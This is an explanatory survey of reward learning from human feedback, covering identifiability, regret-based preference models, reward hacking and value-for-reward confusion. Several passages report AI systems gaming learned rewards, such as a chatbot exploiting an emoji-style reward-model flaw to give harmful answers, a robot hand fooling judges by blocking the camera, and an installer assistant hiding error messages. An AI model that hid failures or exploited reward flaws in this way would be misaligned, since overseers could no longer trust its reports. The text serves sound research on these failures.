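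A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about her rewards than one who never does. In the common Boltzmann-rational model, she takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ measures how the action compares with the best one available and $\beta > 0$ is larger for more careful people. With $\beta = 1$ and the first set of rewards, she leaves the spill about 0.9 times as often as she wipes it up, and practically never throws out the dishes. We can therefore infer from how often she makes each mistake how much worse she thinks it is than the best action.

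A rater's mistakes are informative in comparisons too. Suppose a day can leave the kitchen dirty, tidy or spotless, and a rater who never errs prefers tidy to dirty and spotless to tidy. Her choices fit rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, and equally well 0, 1 and 10. The difference matters if a robot has to choose between a tidy kitchen for certain and a coin flip between dirty and spotless. The certain option is worth 1 under both sets, while the coin flip is worth 0.75 under the first and 5 under the second. A noisy rater who follows the usual formula for comparisons would choose spotless over tidy 62% of the time under the first set and almost always under the second.

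Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage of noisy raters depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. If a rater makes a careless error in one comparison out of ten, however much the options differ in reward, her choice frequencies reveal only how she ranks the options. A learner that applied the usual formula to her choices would infer reward differences whose sizes have nothing to do with her preferences.

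### Ambiguity that shows up in a new environment

Most of these kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback was given. (Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the coin flip showed.) The guarantee can fail if the learner uses the reward in a different environment.

Suppose the robot can carry glasses to the dining table or leave them on the counter, which pays 0. On a dry floor, one glass in ten breaks on the way, and on a wet floor half of them do. Consider two candidate rewards:

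| | Glass arrives intact | Glass breaks | Average on a dry floor | Average on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Alternative reward | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |

On the dry floor, carrying a glass is worth 0.4 on average under both rewards, so every policy has the same expected return under both. No demonstration on that floor can distinguish the two rewards, even if the demonstrator's mistakes are informative. On the wet floor, a robot with the intended reward leaves the glasses on the counter, while one with the alternative reward carries as many as it can because it earns 4 for each glass it breaks.

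Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem has no upper limit. If an action's results have different odds in the new environment than in the old one, then for any number, some reward in the same group gives that action exactly that average reward in the new environment. This holds for all feedback that depends only on the average reward of each action, including the actions of optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. It requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as the reward for a broken glass does.

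Comparisons of full trajectories do better in this example. A person can rule out the alternative reward with a single choice between a run that ended with an intact glass and one that ended with a broken glass. But comparisons don't constrain the reward for unreachable steps. If the training kitchen has no stairs, no number of comparisons there will determine the reward for carrying glasses downstairs. Skalse and colleagues say that what the system learns then depends mostly on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some generalisations over others.

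### Demonstrations in several environments

The wet floor can also help to identify the reward. Write $x$ for the reward when a glass arrives intact and $y$ for the reward when it breaks. If a demonstrator's mistakes show that carrying a glass is worth 0.4 to her on a dry floor and −2 on a wet one, then

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.4 \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = -2$$

The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = -5$, so the two environments together identify a reward that neither identifies alone.

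Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. They proved that a learner that can set the transitions freely can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the precision required. A choice between a certain option and a gamble illustrates why so few experiments can be enough. The learner could offer the demonstrator either a tidy kitchen for certain or a gamble that gives a spotless one with probability $p$ and a dirty one otherwise. The value of $p$ at which she switches shows where the reward for a tidy kitchen lies between the rewards for a dirty one and a spotless one. Each choice halves the range in which that value can lie, so ten choices locate it to about one part in a thousand.

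Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied demonstrators whose choices include some randomness. They showed that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The path from start to goal shows why a second discount factor helps. The shaped reward, which gives 9 and then −9, was built for a discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, a loop between the start and the middle earns $9 - 0.5 \times 10 = 4$, and an agent that circles forever earns about 5.3, while going straight to the goal earns only 4.5. Under the original reward, going to the goal still earns more than circling (0.5 versus 0). A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 who goes to the goal therefore rules out the shaped reward, which a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 could not do.

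Both methods require the person's wishes to stay the same while her surroundings or her patience change. An experimenter could flood a kitchen floor to see whether somebody stops carrying glasses, but nobody can run such an experiment for every situation a household robot might meet. The methods also assume that the learner knows how the person's choices depend on her wishes.

### When nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is

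*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) dropped this last assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, whatever process turns her reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour.

Suppose someone washes up only on Sundays. Several explanations fit her behaviour. The most natural is that she would like a clean kitchen every day but procrastinates. She could also be planning perfectly for a reward she gets only for washing up on Sundays, or always picking the worst option under the opposite reward. Or she could ignore rewards altogether and just wash up on Sundays, in which case she could want anything. Observing her in another house doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

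Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, so we can't assume that the natural one is the simplest. Each strange explanation consists of a description of what she does and a short instruction for turning that description into a reward and a planner. The natural explanation has to specify her wishes and her weaknesses. Since these together produce her behaviour, it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and it may well be longer.

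Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose we multiply the difference between the two rewards in the usual formula by $\beta$, a parameter for the rater's carefulness. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every reward then leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit a careful rater and a perverse rater with the opposite wishes equally well.

In practice, a designer would assume that raters aren't perverse, and would almost always be right. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that a designer can make such assumptions, but they argue that the designer has to supply them, because neither the observed behaviour nor a general preference for simplicity does. Ruling out perverse raters is easy, but it is harder to say which of a person's habits are mistakes and which reflect what she wants.

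### Acting without knowing the reward

If several rewards still fit the feedback, a designer can try to choose a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these rewards the feasible set. They write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. They also criticise the framework of Skalse and colleagues as purely qualitative, because it classes a group of rewards as risky without measuring how much could go wrong.

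They propose to choose the option $x$ with the smallest loss in the worst case:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; L(r, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. If $x$ is a policy, the loss can be the gap between its return and the best possible return. Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. If this loss is too large, the designer needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

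In the glasses example, suppose only the two rewards in the table remain and the floor is wet. Always carrying the glasses loses 2 if the intended reward is the true one, and always leaving them loses 2 if the alternative is. Carrying them half the time loses only 1 in either case, so it is the robust choice, and the uninformativeness is 1. But the household would probably not want a robot to carry half its glasses across a wet floor. Everyone knows that people don't want their glasses broken, but the feasible set doesn't include this knowledge. One comparison between an intact glass and a broken one would reduce the loss to zero, which no choice between the two candidates can guarantee.

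A designer who thought the alternative reward very unlikely could instead weight the candidate rewards by their probability. Lazzati and Metelli do not, because their setting does not provide these probabilities. If the designer wants a single reward, the most robust one may lie outside the feasible set, which means it conflicts with some of the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers one application, estimating how strongly the unknown reward favours one policy over another.

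### Rewards that are almost right

A designer might settle for a reward close to the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a strict standard for when such a proxy is safe to optimise. They call it unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the intended return. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

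Suppose the robot chooses every hour between wiping the counter, mopping the floor and standing idle. The intended rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0, so both rank the three activities in the same order. A robot that always mops earns an average intended reward of 2 and an average proxy reward of 1. A robot that wipes half the time and stands idle the other half averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first behaviour to the second therefore raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average intended reward.

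The theorem generalises this example. If two rewards are non-trivial and do not rank all policies identically, some small shift in how often the agent takes each action in each state raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. An agent that can randomise can make that shift. An agent limited to a finite set of policies may not be able to, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist for such sets. The proxy in the example is unhackable if the agent can choose only among the three pure activities.

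This is a strict standard. In the example, both rewards are highest for a robot that always wipes, so training that found the best policy would do no harm. The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that training would make it or how much harm it would do.

Lukas (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises an analysis by six researchers that quantifies the loss as regret. Regret measures how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible return, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. The researchers asked whether a reward model with a low average error on its training data guarantees a policy with low regret. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for a set-up in which low error does not guarantee low regret.

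If the training data give every action in every state some probability of appearing, then a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But the rarer the least likely action is, the smaller that error has to be. A chatbot can write so many different answers that some will be too rare for anyone to train the reward model to the required accuracy.

Lukas's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any harmful answer, and the reward model is correct except that it gives 2 to harmful answers in the emoji style. If one in 10,000 training answers is of this kind, the model's average error is only 0.0002. Yet the policy that scores highest with the reward model always gives the harmful answer in emoji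 style, so its regret is 1.

The usual RLHF penalty for straying from a reference model offers some protection. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer in emoji style once in 10,000 times and otherwise refuses. The trained chatbot gives the harmful answer about 1.5% of the time with $\lambda = 0.2$, but 69% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the reward model gave the emoji style a reward of 3 instead of 2, its average error would still be only 0.0003, but the chatbot would give the harmful answer 69% of the time even with $\lambda = 0.2$. The six researchers proved that error-regret mismatch can occur with such penalties too, if the training data rarely include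 what a worst-case policy would do.

Collecting more examples of the emoji style doesn't solve the problem in general. If harmful answers come in 10,000 styles that don't overlap, at least one style makes up at most one in 10,000 training answers, however the designer distributes the data. With enough styles, no distribution of training data is safe.

Lukas stresses that these are worst-case results. The data counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits it, even if training would almost never produce that model. In the example, a real network would probably have learned that bomb instructions are harmful in any style, because it recognises the content.

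In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a list of numerical features and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of them. If the answers to the training prompts vary enough in every feature, a sufficiently large number of prompts determines all the weights exactly, with high probability. Otherwise, the weights can't be identified exactly. Li and colleagues then assume that the part of any answer's features that the training data fail to cover shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. Under this condition, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it.

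The two analyses differ in what they assume a rare answer shares with familiar ones. In the worst case that Lukas describes, the reward for the emoji style can be anything, because the model has hardly seen that style. In Li and colleagues' setting, an answer in emoji style shares features such as harmfulness with other answers, so their rewards also determine its reward. But if the reward also depends on a feature for emoji between words, and the training answers don't vary in that feature, they don't determine its weight. The coverage condition rules out this case by assumption.

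Li and colleagues also assume that the true rewards for answers to the training prompts are known rather than inferred from comparisons. They tested the predicted rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features, designed to satisfy the coverage condition. They warn that people who rely on such guarantees where safety is critical could underestimate errors if real preferences are not a weighted sum of the features.

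## What judgements of single moments and short clips reveal

The household could learn a lot by comparing two full days of the robot's work, but few people would watch that much video to give one answer. People usually judge short clips instead or, with chatbots, single replies. To turn these judgements into a reward, a designer has to assume something about how people judge a fragment. If that assumption is wrong, the reward can be bad even when the judgements are sensible.

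### Training on two-second clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that judgements of short clips can be enough to train complex behaviour. They worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. While the agent practised, their software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A person chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said that she couldn't compare them. A reward model learned from her answers, and the agent trained on the model's scores, as in RLHF for chatbots. Both kept learning as she judged more clips, so she kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

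To connect choices with rewards, the researchers applied the usual formula for comparisons to the sum of the rewards in each clip:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observes and does at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's estimate. The sum of the rewards inside a clip is its partial return, which leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends. The formula also has no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip. In practice, the researchers also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

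"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 900 human comparisons of short clips, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for that behaviour. On standard robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. Clips worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. People needed a moment to understand any scene, so judging a second or two of movement took them little longer than judging a still image.

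Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should go on giving feedback while the agent learns. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, with a program that knew the game's score answering in place of a person. On Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The early clips showed a beginner's play and covered too few of the situations that a better player reaches, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

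### What a clip's rewards leave open

The Pong agent went wrong because the comparisons covered too little. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked what could go wrong with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips of a given length. They first assumed that people judge clips by partial return. They proved that, even under this assumption, the comparisons can fit rewards with different optimal policies, and this can happen in three ways.

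Judges who never err reveal only the order of the partial returns. The coin flip between a dirty and a spotless kitchen showed this, and Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble. They also give an example that doesn't involve chance, adapted here to the kitchen. The robot can remove a stain in one step with bleach, at a reward of −2, or in two steps by soaking and then wiping. If soaking and wiping have a reward of −0.5 each, they total −1 and are better than bleach. If they have −1.5 each, they total −3 and bleach is better. In both cases, a judge who compares single steps prefers soaking or wiping to bleach and considers soaking and wiping equally good, so her answers don't show which method the robot should use. As with the coin flip, the right kind of noise in her judgements would reveal more.

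Noise doesn't help with the next problem, which affects tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. If an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, it should get there as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward reverses the optimal behaviour, because an agent that earns +1 per step should never reach the goal. But the predicted choices between ten-step clips stay the same, because every such clip gains 20. The added constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because an episode that ends when a robot falls over already reveals something about the task, but this also avoided the problem with added constants.

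Finally, comparisons of one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor. A chatbot might give a passable answer now, with a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, or it might ask a clarifying question, with a reward of 0, and give an excellent answer in the next turn, with a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking is better, since $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, which is more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.2, the quick answer is better. If raters judge each reply only by its own reward, their comparisons are the same in both cases. This matters because the best-known chatbots learned from comparisons of single replies.

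### Judging the decisions in a clip

People may not judge clips by partial return. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip includes a negative reward, so partial return favours the first, in which the car is about to crash. Most viewers would probably prefer the second.

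Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its decisions reduced the return that was still possible. If the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under an optimal policy. Take an agent that is five steps from its goal, with a reward of −1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, while the second has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. If we put regrets in place of partial returns in the usual formula, with the lower one preferred, about 98% of choices should go to the first clip.

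When outcomes depend on chance, regret uses the expected result of each action instead of the actual one, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad choice even if the ticket wins. The two models make the same predictions when chance plays no part and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Their predictions differ for clips that stop midway or start in different states.

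Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons determine the optimal policies, even if the judges never err and nobody knows their discount factor. The clips that no other clip beats have zero regret and contain only optimal actions, so one can find an optimal policy by seeing which actions appear in them. But this works because the judges can already recognise optimal behaviour. The proof shows that judges can convey this knowledge through comparisons, but it offers little help with tasks they don't understand.

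To find out which model describes people better, the researchers asked volunteers recruited online to compare clips of a delivery van on a grid of roads. They first taught each person the rewards as sums of money, with a gain of $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. They dropped the answers of people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

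| Model of the choices | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Approximate probability given to a person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the answers better, though neither model predicted them well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed than before, which partial return can't explain. The researchers had designed the task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were hard to work out. People therefore couldn't fully meet the regret model's assumption, but it still did better.

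They also trained policies on these comparisons. Both models led to near-optimal driving with several hundred comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with sets of about 18 to 90. The researchers had gathered part of the data specifically to help the partial return model. Without those data, it led to worse-than-random driving.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

If partial return describes people this poorly, it is surprising that methods based on it work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. They suppose that judges follow the regret model while engineers fit the partial-return formula. The network then learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally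 throughout:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The first of these two returns is $Q^*(s,a)$. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

Engineers who treat this advantage function as a reward make a mostly harmless mistake. An agent that always takes the best action earns 0 at every step, and no policy can earn more. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Potential shaping with the ideal potential also turns the true reward into the advantage, so using the advantage as a reward speeds up learning.

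A learned advantage always contains errors, however, and the comparisons determine it only up to an added constant. This matters when the agent can return to a state it has already visited. If the learned advantages around some loop add up to a positive total, an agent that doesn't discount can repeat the loop forever and never finish the task. If every loop's total is negative, the agent will end the episode even when it ought to continue. Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the highest loop total strongly predicted which policies performed poorly across 1,080 training runs, all with simulated judges.

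One partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every further step has a reward of 0. This gives the learned numbers a fixed reference point, and in tests it improved performance a great deal. A simpler method is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest learned advantage. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change which action that is.

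Chatbot training is often already close to the simpler method, because it usually treats each reply as a complete episode, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This would make the chatbot ignore the rest of the conversation under the partial-return model, but under the regret model the raters have already taken the rest into account. In the earlier example, a rater who expects the excellent answer gives the clarifying question an advantage of 0 and the quick answer an advantage of −2 (if she doesn't discount the next turn). A chatbot that maximises advantage at each turn therefore asks the question. Knox and colleagues don't test whether raters of chatbots actually look ahead like this. If the raters misjudge where a conversation is heading, a chatbot trained this way will learn the same mistake.

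### Value mistaken for reward

Knox and colleagues' reassurance depends on the exact function that training recovers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a similar confusion with a much worse outcome. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

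They assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value of the state where it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V^*(s_T)$$

Consider two clips of a single step, both starting in state $s$, one leading to $s'$ and the other to $s''$. The judge's choice depends on the difference between their bootstrapped returns:

$$[r(s) + V^*(s')] - [r(s) + V^*(s'')] = V^*(s') - V^*(s'')$$

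The reward in the starting state cancels, leaving only the values. An engineer who uses the partial-return formula attributes the same choice to a difference in reward, $\hat r(s') - \hat r(s'')$. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that if there are unlimited comparisons of this kind, and they link all the states directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is some mixture of the true reward and the value function.

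Christiano and colleagues had already noticed a similar effect. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, their robots did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model gave positive rewards to whatever usually came before a high reward. In a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent again outperformed one trained on the game's own score. These results might mean that treating value as reward simply gives the agent useful hints.

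Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how badly this can go. They leave the states abstract, but we can think of a robot that bakes bread. It spends most of its time waiting for flour, which arrives with probability $\varepsilon = 1/100$ at each step. Once it has flour, it kneads the dough, which makes a mess and has reward −1. It can then knead for another step or serve the bread, which has reward $M = 20$ and sends it back to waiting.

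The wait lasts 100 steps on average, and kneading and serving take one step each, so a full cycle averages 102 steps. Each cycle earns $-1 + 20 = 19$, or about $19/102 \approx 0.19$ per step. This matches the paper's formula for the best possible average, $\varepsilon(M-1)/(1+2\varepsilon)$. A robot that kneads forever averages $-1$ per step, the worst possible average.

Now let the proxy reward equal the intended one, except that kneading earns 1. A full cycle earns $1 + 20 = 21$, or about 0.21 per step. Kneading forever earns 1 per step, so the policy that maximises the proxy never serves any bread. Any kneading reward above $20/101$, or about 0.2, has the same effect, even though at 0.2 serving still earns a hundred times as much as kneading.

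Comparisons of single steps would produce a far larger error. Because the robot works indefinitely, Marklund and colleagues define value as the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. If we set the value of waiting to 0, the value of serving is $20 - 0.19 = 19.81$ and the value of kneading is $-1 - 0.19 + 19.81 = 18.63$.

| State | Intended reward | Proxy in the example | Reward learned from single-step comparisons |
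|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for flour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kneading | −1 | 1 | 18.63 |
| Serving bread | 20 | 20 | 19.81 |
| Average per step, full cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average per step, kneading forever | −1 | 1 | 18.63 |

The judges are right that kneading is nearly as good a position as serving, because bread is only a step away. But the value of kneading comes from the bread, and a robot that receives this value as a reward at every step can collect it without ever serving any bread. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the first and last columns, kneading forever becomes optimal once value, the last column, has a weight of about 6%. Marklund and colleagues proved that giving value any fixed weight, however small, leads to the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

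Using advantage as the reward would avoid this problem. A reward model that scored actions as well as states, and learned from judges who followed the regret model, would give the robot 0 for going on to serve and −1.19 for each extra step of kneading. An agent rewarded for value, which measures how good a position is, can collect that reward repeatedly by staying in a good position. Advantage measures what a decision changes, so staying there without using the position counts as a loss.

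The environment makes it fragile because the high-reward state is hard to revisit, and a state that usually leads there is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, while standing on the ladder kept producing reward.

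Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who compulsively wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from choices between therapy transcripts might give credit for each short period of resistance. A cured patient leaves, so the system would get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. They expect that a provider would notice and fix this fault, but worry that the next intermediate goal would cause the same problem.

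Their theorems about severe failure apply only to the three-state environment, and they say that their definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems. The bootstrapped-return model also assumes that judges expect the agent to act optimally after the clip ends. A judge who had watched the robot knead for an hour would presumably stop expecting bread. Collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after their results in Pong, might therefore correct some of these errors, but only if the judges realise that the robot is stuck, which is hard to do from a two-second clip because a robot that kneads forever looks the same as one that is about to serve.

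### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges may have to guess what happened during a clip as well as what comes after it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post on the 2017 experiments, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

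Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. In their model, a judge sees some observations, forms a belief about which trajectory produced them, and compares the returns that she expects under this belief. Standard RLHF takes her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the policy that looks best to her. Write $G$ for a trajectory's true return and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the return that the judge expects after seeing her part of it. Her two possible errors are

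$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the judge overestimates the return, and $E^-$ is the amount by which she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to compare the trained policy with a truly optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy makes the judge overestimate the return more on average and also looks better to her. In overjustification, it makes her underestimate the return less on average but has a lower true return.

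Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The judge sees only the log. Suppose half of all attempts fail. A success is worth 7, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6 (because it is harder to fix), and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try. She therefore estimates the return at −0.6.

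| Policy | True average return | Average return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors looks best to the judge, so training favours it. It would still look best unless she put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

Overjustification occurs when a judge is too suspicious. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves the log empty unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of text that the user doesn't want. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 5, and a long log reduces that value by 1. If the judge thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the installation worked or that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, she rates it 2.5. She rates a success with a long log 4, so the assistant learns to produce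 long logs, and the user gets 4 instead of 5.

Lang and colleagues assumed that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. They proved that if the policy that looks best to her is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to her, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gave household examples of both when Filan interviewed him in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch. He can also carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, although this slows him down and interrupts their television. Emmons stresses that deceptive inflation is defined without reference to an agent's reasoning. An agent can learn this behaviour by trial and error, without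 any model of what the judge believes.

One fix is to include the judge's beliefs in the formula. If engineers know how likely she thinks each explanation of an empty log is, they can look for rewards that would produce her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that, in the full version of the logging example, this method determines the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy.

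Modelling the judge's beliefs perfectly isn't enough in the hidden-error example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had turned error messages off, so the judge's choices reveal only an average of the rewards for these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she considers each. If she thinks they are equally likely, rewards of 7 and 7 fit her choices, but so do 0 for an ordinary success and 14 for a success with error messages off. An assistant trained on the second pair would hide errors. More comparisons don't help, because she still can't tell the two kinds of success apart.

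Lang and colleagues tested the repair on four simulated cases, two for each example. Standard training failed to produce the optimal policy in all four, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account produced it in three. In one of those three, the comparisons didn't determine the return, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that if the comparisons do determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

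In these simulations, the researchers knew the judge's beliefs because they had specified them. Real judges differ from one another, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what judges expect about the features those judges care about. They also mention combining many easily collected judgements based on partial views with a few based on full inspection, which are harder to collect.

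## How people give rewards and write reward functions

A person who compares two clips only has to say which one is better. People can also give rewards directly, by pressing a key while the agent acts, or write a function that computes them. Studies of both practices have found that a common mistake is to reward whatever looks good at the moment without adding up the total reward an agent could collect by repeating it.

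### Praise that adds up

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, is a method for learning from a live trainer who watches the agent and signals reward or punishment. People need time to react, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so TAMER spreads each signal over the agent's last few actions. It then fits a model $\hat R_H(s,a)$ of the reward that the trainer would give for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

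$$a = \arg\max_a \hat R_H(s,a)$$

This amounts to a discount factor of 0, because the agent treats each reward as feedback on its latest action and ignores future rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that everyone else who trained agents on human rewards had also discounted future rewards heavily. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, for example, used a discount factor of 0.75 for a simulated cooking task, so a reward ten steps away counted for less than 6% of its full value. Engineers who program their rewards rarely use a discount factor below 0.9.

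Spreading a signal backwards in time assumes that the trainer is judging past actions, but a trainer may also want to influence what the agent does next. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes how users in the cooking task, Sophie's Kitchen, could point to an object on the screen, and the agent then took actions that led to it. If a trainer has only a reward key and presses it to encourage the next step, TAMER credits the actions the agent has just taken.

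With a longer horizon, a trainer can easily make the mistake that sent the bicycle agent round in circles. Suppose she gives 1 for every step along a corridor towards a goal and nothing for a step away from it. One step from the goal, the agent can enter it and end the episode, or step back and forth forever:

$$\text{enter} = 1 \qquad \text{circle} = 0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

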